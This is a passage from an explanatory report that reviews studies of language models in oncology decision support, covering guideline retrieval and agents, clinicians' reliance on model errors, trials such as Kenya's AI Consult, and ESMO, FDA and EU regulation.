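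In several comparisons on fuller cases, models given guideline text also did better, but often the models themselves differed too. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with a Turkish tumour board's decisions on 300 patients. Gemini 2.5 received the US National Cancer Institute's whole colorectal guideline, about 85,000 tokens, in every prompt. Unlike retrieval, this avoids the risk of leaving out a relevant passage. MedGemma 27B, a much smaller model trained on medical text, received no guideline.

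| | Gemini 2.5 with guideline | MedGemma without guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of treatment as the board | 85.0% | 70.3–73.5% |
| Recommendations rated harmful | 2.3% | 12.3–14.7% |

The ranges for MedGemma cover its results at two settings, one of which makes its answers more random than the other. Its most common mistake was overtreatment. The board chose surveillance for 84 patients, but MedGemma at the less random setting recommended chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of them. Gemini recommended it for eight.

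This comparison doesn't show how much the guideline helped, because Gemini might have beaten MedGemma without it. Farzaliyeva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that their hardware couldn't run MedGemma with such a long prompt. They could still have run Gemini without the guideline, which would have been a fairer test. Even with the guideline, Gemini made a serious kind of error. The board recommended surgery or another procedure for nine patients, and for six of them Gemini recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer, not cure it.

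*Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) also compared three systems that differed in both retrieval method and underlying model, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A broader comparison on 216 vignettes, covering cancers from leukaemia to gynaecological cancers, also found that a system retrieving from NCCN's guidelines scored higher and hallucinated less than a model alone or one retrieving from the research literature. But serious failures were still frequent for gynaecological cancers and for cancers that had spread to the brain, even though the answers read fluently.

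ASCO's AI assistant allows a better comparison because it adds the society's guidelines to Gemini, which researchers also tested alone. HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2026) reports the results in an interview with Chinmay Jani, an oncologist at the University of Miami. Jani and colleagues wrote 12 cases of advanced lung cancer with an EGFR mutation, six for first-line treatment and six for second-line, and compared the tools' rankings of four treatments with the opinions of five specialists. In first-line cases, the ASCO assistant agreed with the specialists about 80% of the time and did better than Gemini alone. In second-line cases, no tool agreed with them more than about 49% of the time.

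The tools probably did better than chance, although Jani compares 49% to a coin flip, because a random guess among four treatments would match the specialists' first choice only a quarter of the time. Each group had only six cases, so a single case could change the result considerably. The drop is still plausible, because second-line treatment also depends on how the tumour became resistant, and new trial results take time to reach the guidelines that the assistant uses.

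### Beyond the guideline

Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, measured more directly where guidelines are not enough. Their agent for blood cancers, HemaGuide, first sorts each case into one of three types. For standard cases, it uses guideline flowcharts stored as plain text. For more advanced cases, it searches the literature and more than 2,000 earlier decisions by the hospital's tumour boards. For cases where the decision depends on a mutation, it uses software that assesses how likely the mutation is to drive cancer.

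The researchers tested different combinations of these parts on 15 cases, five of each type. Two haematologists scored the advice against the tumour board's decision, and a score of at least 8 out of 10 counted as a match. With only the flowcharts, the system matched the board on all five standard cases but only one of the five advanced cases. Adding earlier cases, literature and more context raised this to four of the advanced cases. The complete agent matched the board on 13 of the 15 cases. The model alone matched it on none, though its answers still averaged 4.1 points.

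Five cases of each type is a very small sample, but the complete agent also did well in larger tests. It matched the board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second German hospital and in 82.8% of 64 live cases that it assessed the day before the board met. About half of the disagreements concerned a different regimen that guidelines also allowed. The evaluators found hallucinations in two of 664 cases.

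The researchers excluded 87 cases from the second hospital because diagnostic information was missing, and earlier tests suggest that models handle such gaps badly. HemaGuide also improved the best proprietary models less than it improved open models, so a hospital that already uses a leading model may see a smaller benefit. Earlier decisions can pass on a hospital's habits along with its expertise, although the agreement with the second hospital suggests that this wasn't a large problem.

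### When more text doesn't help

Web search could make up for slow guideline updates, since it can find a trial published yesterday. It also brings in weaker sources. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, tested models on 282 real questions that patients and families had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer specialists in training wrote the marking schemes, and GPT-5 did the marking. On 40 questions that called for references, the researchers compared answers with and without search:

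| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 63.9% |

Both falls could easily be due to chance, so the result shows no sign of a benefit. The models usually searched when necessary, but they sometimes left out useful information that they had included without search. In an answer about clinical trials, for example, a model explained the phases of a trial correctly without search but didn't mention them with it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that material from the web keeps the model from using its existing knowledge.

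A link can also support a statement without being a good source. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links supported its statements in 95.8% of cases, but when the marking scheme required a particular type of source, such as a published study, it supplied that type only 52.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5. Newer models may search better, and doctors ask different questions from patients, so hospitals should repeat the comparison with their own questions before turning search on.

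### The myeloma comparison

Even when a system's answers are mostly accurate, doctors may have to edit them before use. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (Zhai, Bar and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on 50 scenarios about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Three specialists rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Mostly or completely accurate | Contained a hallucination | Ready to use without editing |
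|---|---|---|---|
| HopeAI (agent) | 82.0% | 5.3% | 25.3% |
| o1-preview | 64.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Myelo (retrieval) | 58.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

HopeAI did best, but the 25.3% makes its answers look more dependable than they were. It represents 38 "ready" ratings out of 150. The specialists disagreed about readiness on 32 of HopeAI's 50 answers (64%), and each of those must have received at least one "ready" rating. That leaves at most six for the other 18 answers, so all three specialists can have agreed that an answer was ready in at most two scenarios.

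Many of the errors concerned whether a drug was available at the time or which line of therapy it was approved for. Myelo and all three general models recommended belantamab mafodotin, which was off the market at the time. HopeAI, o1-preview and Claude recommended two newer drugs for patients who had had only two or three earlier lines of treatment, although US regulators had approved them only for patients who had had at least four. Retrieval and agents should be good at preventing these errors, so the failures are more informative than the overall scores.

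Two of the paper's authors work for HopeAI's maker and own shares in it. The raters were independent academics, and outside statisticians did the analysis, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The paper dates all the answers to June 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until that September. It also says in one place that the general models used only their own knowledge, and in another that they had live web search. The comparison therefore can't show what retrieval or an agent adds, especially as the systems used different underlying models and Myelo's makers designed it for patients as well as professionals. All the general models are more than two years old.

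### Running the guideline as a program

Developers can turn a guideline into a program that chooses the branch, instead of giving the model the guideline to read. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s, but older systems needed someone to enter the patient's details in a fixed format. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx, which uses a language model to put those details into that format.

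For Helen, the model would read her record and fill in a set of fields, such as "mismatch repair: intact" and "RAS: wild-type". The program would use these to work out other facts, such as her stage, and then follow the guideline's branches to the permitted treatments. The model would then write a recommendation using only the guideline text for those treatments. The same entries always lead to the same branch, and a doctor can check each step.

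Lu and colleagues tried this with small models on cases invented by Chen, Jiang and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.2% for the model alone. Retrieving parts of the guideline lowered the score to 76.0%. A system in which several copies of the model discussed each case scored 77.2%, although it called the model about 20 times per case instead of once.

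The 96.3% is inflated because the cases came from the same guidelines that the program runs. On Li and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, MedDEx scored less than one percentage point higher than the model alone. The program often left several permitted options on these questions, and the model had to choose between them.

The researchers also tested whether better prompts could replace the program. They gave a small model the correct stage and other facts about patients with lung cancer and asked it to choose which of nine guideline scenarios applied. Each row of the table adds to the prompt in the row above, except the last, which gives the program's result.

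| Method | Exact scenario | Broad group of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Plus the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Giving the model the rules helped a great deal. With step-by-step reasoning added, it matched the program at identifying the broad group but got no better at finding the exact scenario. The worked examples made it much worse at finding the exact scenario, especially for metastatic cancer, where its score fell from 52.1% to 11.0%. The model may have copied an example's answer instead of applying the rules, but this is a guess. Extra guideline text also lowered a model's score for agreement with the reference treatment plan, from 65.5 to 49.8, when it received all nine guideline sections instead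 of only the relevant one.

The program's accuracy depends on the facts it receives. In a separate test, it chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when the model filled in separate fields, but in 24.7% when it worked from a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage. Even the full system got the exact stage right in 18% to 32% of cases. Larger models would probably read the records better, but they might also follow written rules better, so the program's advantage over them could be smaller. The reference scenarios came from an automatic keyword search of doctors' plans, so some of the program's answers that were counted as errors may have been correct.

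### Which errors remain

| Design | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from chosen documents | Outdated or forgotten recommendations | Old documents in the index, missed passages, the right passage for the wrong patient |
| Whole guideline in the prompt | Missed passages | Choosing the wrong branch |
| Web search | Ignorance of very recent results | Weak sources, omission of things the model knew |
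| Agent with tools | Wrong arithmetic, facts nobody supplied | Skipped tools, wrong results passed from step to step |
| Guideline run as a program | Wrong turns between written branches | Misread records, outdated rules, patients the rules don't cover |

The designs can be combined, and HemaGuide already comes close to doing so. It also checks its flowcharts against the guideline publishers' websites and alerts users to updates, which addresses one of the simplest failures, following an outdated guideline. But every design in the table can produce a well-sourced plan that is wrong for the patient if the input includes an old RAS result or omits a course of oxaliplatin. A program that runs the guideline makes these errors easier to catch because it needs only a short list of facts, which Helen's oncologist could check against her record in a minute or two before the system recommends anything.

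## Do clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

A doctor can check a short list of facts in a minute or two, but a whole treatment plan takes longer and its errors are harder to see. Even so, most proposals for using models in cancer care depend on a clinician reviewing the output, and regulators give that review legal weight.

In the earlier example, a model used last year's creatinine and so calculated a carboplatin dose of 444 mg. To stop the error, the oncologist has to question a dose that looks ordinary, find time to open the laboratory record, and overrule the software. A tired doctor at the end of a clinic could fail at any of these steps.

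People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It affected medicine before LLMs existed. In one study cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

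### When the model was wrong and the doctor was right

The most detailed test with an LLM comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

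Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table below, calculated from the paper's counts, separates the decisions by whether CORA was right.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right unaided | Doctor right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
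| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

On the questions CORA got wrong, doctors' unaided answers were right in 48 of 92 decisions (52%), compared with 71% overall. With CORA, doctors changed 17 of those 48 right answers (35%) to wrong ones and corrected none of the 44 they had first got wrong. Questions that mislead a model may often mislead doctors too, so judging by a doctor's general competence is likely to overestimate how many of the model's errors that doctor will catch.

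CORA could have corrected the doctors in 171 decisions, but in 61 of these they didn't take the correction. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did using their own judgement. Human review therefore doesn't always improve the result. However, these were exam-style questions, and a doctor in a clinic often has information that the model doesn't.

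The citations seem to have affected which wrong answers the doctors accepted. Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues suspect that doctors read a passage about the right disease and drug as proof that the drug suits the patient, even though the passage may not establish this.

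These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged the passages generously because they already found the answer convincing. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, and none that reconsidered the question without seeing CORA's answer. The doctors committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, which may have made them harder to sway than doctors who read the model's answer first.

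### Training and warnings

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in GPT-4o's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

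Another possible remedy is to tell doctors how good the model is. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 physicians and an invented decision tool for multiple myeloma. The tool didn't use an LLM. It showed survival curves and side effects for two treatments, "red" and "blue", first from a simulated clinical trial and then from a simulated model that made predictions for the individual patient. The physicians chose a treatment before learning how the researchers had supposedly trained and tested the model.

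In every scenario, the trial results favoured the red treatment. In one, the model predicted no survival benefit from red for this patient, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. In another, it also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 (88%) switched. The physicians had not yet seen any information about the model's quality.

Those switches weren't necessarily mistakes, because the patient in both scenarios had a high-risk form of myeloma, and a good individual prediction could reasonably outweigh a trial's average result. The switches in a third scenario are more worrying, because the patient was too frail to have qualified for the trial and had kidney disease, which the model's training data didn't cover. After seeing the model's prediction, 23 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the model had not trained on similar patients, their confidence fell,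 but only three changed their choice again. One physician found the disclosure reassuring, saying in an interview, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it".

Disclosure had a larger effect in a similar scenario, where nine physicians changed their choice. But 20 of the 32 physicians couldn't correctly describe a validation check whose result they had just used to rate the model. Nearly all the physicians were still in training, half of them in general internal medicine, so experienced myeloma specialists might do better. The study also made physicians choose between two treatments with no agreed right answer, so it is better evidence of how readily they follow a model than of how often this harms a patient.

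### Does fact-checking raise trust in the right answers?

Some developers try to make errors easier to find with atomic fact-checking, which splits a recommendation into separate claims and links each one to a passage in a guideline. For Helen, one claim might be that her tumour has wild-type RAS, and another that ESMO recommends an EGFR antibody for tumours like hers.

Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology*, tested the method in a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 trust ratings. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The standardised effect was large, at 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation.

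Higher trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are correct. The trial's abstract reports an overall rise in trust but not whether trust rose for wrong recommendations. If it rose equally for right and wrong ones, clinicians would trust about two-thirds of the wrong ones, up from about a quarter. Trust in wrong recommendations might well have risen less than that, because a clinician who checks each claim has a good chance of spotting an invented test result or a misquoted guideline.

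Omissions are harder to find with atomic fact-checking. A plan for Helen could contain only true, well-sourced claims and still leave out that she wants to protect her hands. To show that atomic fact-checking makes care safer, researchers would need to report clinicians' trust separately for right and wrong recommendations, and record what the clinicians then decided.

Oncologists don't seem especially credulous about language models. *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, a survey of gynaecological cancer doctors, reports median scores of 4 for general trust in the systems' recommendations and 7 for intention to try them. But a doctor's general opinion of such systems may not predict their reaction to a fluent, well-referenced answer about a particular patient.

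### The time that checking takes

In *What matters when generative artificial intelligence enters the clinic*, Ehsan, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models save radiation oncologists work. They interviewed eight oncologists to find useful tasks, then tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024 and again in March 2025. The four tasks were summarising a scan report, summarising a consultation note, writing to an insurer to justify a treatment, and planning radiotherapy for a cancer that had spread to the spine. Two radiation oncologists scored the results.

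Every model's summaries scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy on both dates. The treatment plans did much worse. In the first round, Gemini and Copilot each needed several follow-up questions and gave inconsistent answers. Seven months later, ChatGPT had improved, but Copilot's plan had become less complete. The researchers concluded that the time spent asking follow-up questions and checking for invented information and contradictions cancelled out any time saved.

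In the March 2025 letters to the insurer, all three models scored 2 out of 5 for their citations, a score the researchers gave only when every citation was invented or irrelevant. A doctor would have had to do the extra work of looking up each one to find this out.

The study used only one case per task and did not measure checking time in minutes, and its raters knew which model they were scoring. Newer models may need less correction. Still, the contrast between tasks makes sense, because checking a treatment plan means working through much of the decision again.

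Doctors can also miss more errors when a model's output is slow to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, doctors would be least likely to check difficult treatment decisions, where models make the most mistakes.

Human reviewers can miss errors even in straightforward documents. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted errors, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or conflicting laboratory values, in invented discharge summaries. Cancer specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.8% and o4-mini-high 87.8%, while Gemma 3 27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, detected 35.6%.

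A hospital could therefore use a second model to check the first. This should work well for finding contradictions within a record, although false alarms would take up some of the time saved. It may work less well for treatment choices. Nine leading models all failed many of the same guideline questions in the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, so a second model might approve the first one's mistake.

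### How many errors get through?

The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers notice:

errors that get through = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 15 get through:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.70) = 15

Now suppose that after months of good answers the reviewers relax and catch only 40%. The model hasn't changed, but twice as many errors get through:

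1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 30

Both catch rates are invented, but measured ones aren't reassuring. Specialists caught 47.8% of the errors in discharge summaries, and at that rate 26 errors would get through. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors ended with the right answer in 34% of the decisions where the model was wrong. At that rate, 33 would get through. Neither test reproduces an oncologist reviewing a real patient's plan, so the true catch rate could be higher or lower.

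There is some evidence that doctors become less vigilant after a run of good answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

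The experiment shows that even experts follow wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how much the ten initial correct suggestions contributed to this, because no group started with a mix of correct and wrong ones. Nobody seems to have measured how the share of an LLM's mistakes that oncologists catch changes over months of use.

A decline would be understandable, though. If each review takes five minutes, checking 1,000 recommendations takes about 83 hours. A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 errors finds one about every 2.4 hours. If a better model makes ten errors and the reviewer catches seven, the reviewer finds one about every 12 hours, and few people stay alert for that long when almost everything they read is correct.

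A better model can still make care safer even if its reviewers become less careful. If reviewers caught 40% of errors, a model that made 25 errors instead of 50 would leave 15 uncaught, the same number as the original model with attentive reviewers. A hospital therefore needs to know both the model's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate. A silent-mode test, which runs the system on live cases without showing its output to the treating clinicians, can measure only the error rate.

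### Comparing teams with and without the tool

Unaided clinicians make mistakes too. One tumour board replaced a quarter of the plans that surgeons had proposed, although not all of those plans can have been errors. The tool should therefore be judged by comparing teams that have it with teams that don't. If a team using the tool made 30 wrong decisions in 1,000, the tool would be improving safety if the team would have made 40 without it, even if all 30 started with the model, but doing harm if the team would have made only 20.

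By this standard, CORA helped. The doctors' wrong answers fell from 215 to 128, even though some right answers became wrong. But even with fewer errors in total, the result can be worse if the new errors are more dangerous than the ones the tool prevents.

Earlier results with general medical cases were mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without an LLM. The median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, physicians performed modestly better with GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

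These experiments all used written or simulated cases. To find out whether patients do better, researchers have to follow patients.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

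AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. As the officer typed notes, it checked the diagnosis and treatment and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

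Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups; one clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the tool group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial didn't show a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

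The trial found no sign of serious harm either. Across both groups, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. But the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. The panel judged 918 of the tool's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. At least 634 of the unjustified responses must have concerned advice that the panel had rated safe. In these clinics, officers failed to act fully on good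 advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

The tool did improve the officers' notes and the treatment plans recorded in them. An earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). Patients in the later trial still didn't clearly benefit, perhaps because most people with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does.

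That is one reason to be careful about applying the result to oncology. A wrong cancer treatment can do lasting damage, and its effects may take months to appear, so a 14-day follow-up could miss them. Oncologists are also specialists, so a model has less room to improve on their decisions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a similar caution about richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

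Another difference is that AI Consult checked a plan the officer had already entered, whereas many cancer tools propose the treatment themselves and leave the doctor to find any mistakes. If AI Consult missed something, the patient still got the officer's own plan. An oncology tool could work the same way, by waiting for the oncologist's plan and then warning about a missing RAS result or an out-of-date creatinine result.

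### Trials with cancer patients

No published trial seems to have tested whether an LLM's treatment advice changes cancer patients' survival or side effects. The closest trials are about communication. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes a randomised phase II trial in which an LLM helped answer questions from men awaiting prostate cancer surgery. The trial measured the patients' anxiety and the doctors' workload.

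In another trial, also reported by The ASCO Post, researchers alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to receive standard CT reports or versions simplified by Llama 3.3 70B. They measured patients' comprehension and reading time. A radiologist had to review every simplified report, so the results apply to the model and reviewer together.

A trial in Guangzhou, China, studies a task closer to treatment decisions. It randomly assigns 40 junior clinicians to write tumour board reports with or without an LLM, using 20 cases from five types of cancer, according to FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports*. It will compare the accuracy of the clinicians' recommendations and the time they spend, but not patient outcomes.

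A trial of patient outcomes might be more practical in oncology than in primary care, because bad outcomes are more common. Suppose 30% of patients on a certain chemotherapy have a severe side effect, and a tool that checks doses and blood results could reduce this to 24%. A trial with about 860 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more patients if each doctor treated many of them, as in Kenya, but still far fewer than 100,000.

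## What rules apply, and who is responsible for errors?

Doctors are using language models without waiting for trials of patient outcomes. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey use AI in their work, more than double the share in 2023. Their most common use is summarising research and standards of care. The 81% figure covers every specialty and includes tasks such as writing up visits, so it doesn't show how many doctors ask AI for treatment advice.

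### Use in cancer care

In *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 radiotherapy patients and 200 professionals in Germany between March 2024 and February 2025. They reported current use by 69.5% of the professionals and 18.2% of the patients. But the question was whether people had ever interacted with an AI such as ChatGPT, so these figures could include people who had used one only once, for something unrelated to medicine.

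The two groups are also hard to compare. The patients all came from one Munich department, where 91% of those invited took part. The professionals, only half of whom were physicians, responded to a link sent to about 2,000 email addresses and posted on social media, so people with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer.

Doctors' estimates of how many patients use AI vary widely. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians believed that at least half of their patients used AI tools, while 29% said that no patient had told them about using a chatbot (The ASCO Post, *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*). Oncologists in an October 2025 industry survey put the share at about half (EMARKETER, *Oncologists report about half of cancer patients are using AI for information*). Most of them weren't yet using tools such as ASCO's guideline assistant (Impiricus and Klick Health,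 *Beyond the Molecule*, 2025).

Use has probably grown since then. An OpenEvidence executive told a conference panel that nearly 65% of US physicians use the product and that it answers about 2 million queries a day (Gallagher, 2026, *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*). These are the company's own figures and cover all of medicine. In August 2026, AJMC (2026) reported that OneOncology, a network of US cancer practices, was building OpenEvidence into the software its doctors use daily.

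Professional societies supply the text behind some of these products. ASCO has its own assistant and has also licensed its guidelines to OpenEvidence, which added them in May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *OpenEvidence Embeds ASCO Guidelines into Oncology AI Model*. OpenEvidence also includes NCCN's guidelines, which are drawn as flowcharts. Adding them took a new image-reading model and six to eight months of checks. A licence shows where the text comes from, but it doesn't show that the society has tested how the product applies it to a patient.

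### What ESMO asks for

ESMO published its own advice in October 2025, the *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), known as ELCAP. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 20 experts reviewed the literature and used a Delphi process to agree on recommendations. The panel included specialists in oncology, AI, statistics and ethics, and also represented patients' views. It produced 23 consensus statements, according to Healthcare in Europe's *New 3-tier framework sets safety standards for LLMs in oncology*, and sorted the uses of language models into three types:

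| Type | Examples | What ESMO asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools for patients | Chatbots that explain treatment or help with symptoms | Supervision by a care team, clear rules for passing a patient to a clinician, data protection |
| 2. Tools for professionals | Decision support, documentation, translation | Formal validation, openness about limitations, a human who is accountable for clinical decisions |
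| 3. Background systems in hospitals | Data extraction, automatic summaries, matching patients to trials | Testing before use, continuous monitoring, new validation when processes or data sources change |

Background systems can contribute to errors even though they don't advise anyone directly. If one summarizes Helen's record and leaves out her DPYD result, her oncologist may not know that a model wrote the summary. ESMO therefore wants clinicians to know when such systems are running. Miriam Koopman, who co-wrote ELCAP, also warns in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that gaps in a record can lead a model to invent clinical details.

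ELCAP is voluntary. Its advice reflects expert consensus, which does not show whether following that advice makes care safer. ELCAP covers only models that assist people under supervision, and the panel left agents that act on their own to later guidance.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law is more specific. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but a law called the 21st Century Cures Act excludes decision support software that meets four criteria:

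1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

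The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. In January 2026 it replaced the 2022 version, which some critics thought was stricter than the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and makes a small correction to the 6 January version.

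The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software uses. A tool that measures the tumours on Helen's CT scans is a device, but one that reads the radiologist's report may not be. A tool that uses a laboratory's finding that her RAS gene is normal can also meet the criterion, but one that works from the full file of variants produced by a sequencing machine is a device. Ferber and colleagues' first oncology agent would fail this criterion because it analysed scans and tissue slides.

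The main change in 2026 concerns the third criterion, under which the FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but regards a single specific instruction as a device function. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other criteria. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

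The fourth criterion matters most for language models. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the tool is for and what information it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The tool should also show the doctor what is known and unknown about the patient. A tool that recommended cetuximab without mentioning that Helen's RAS result was missing would not meet this recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

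The FDA's guidance cites automation bias as a reason for requiring independent review. But the criterion requires only that doctors be able to review the advice. It sets no standard for how often they catch mistakes, and in experiments they have missed many. The FDA says only that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases.

A developer whose product meets all four criteria can sell it without FDA review. After giving notice and taking comments, the government can reverse this exclusion for a particular function if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. The exclusion doesn't cover tools that advise patients. The FDA regards these as devices, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk ones.

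### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating patients. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa, so an independent organisation has to assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

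These rules may change. The European Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and Parliament is still considering it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

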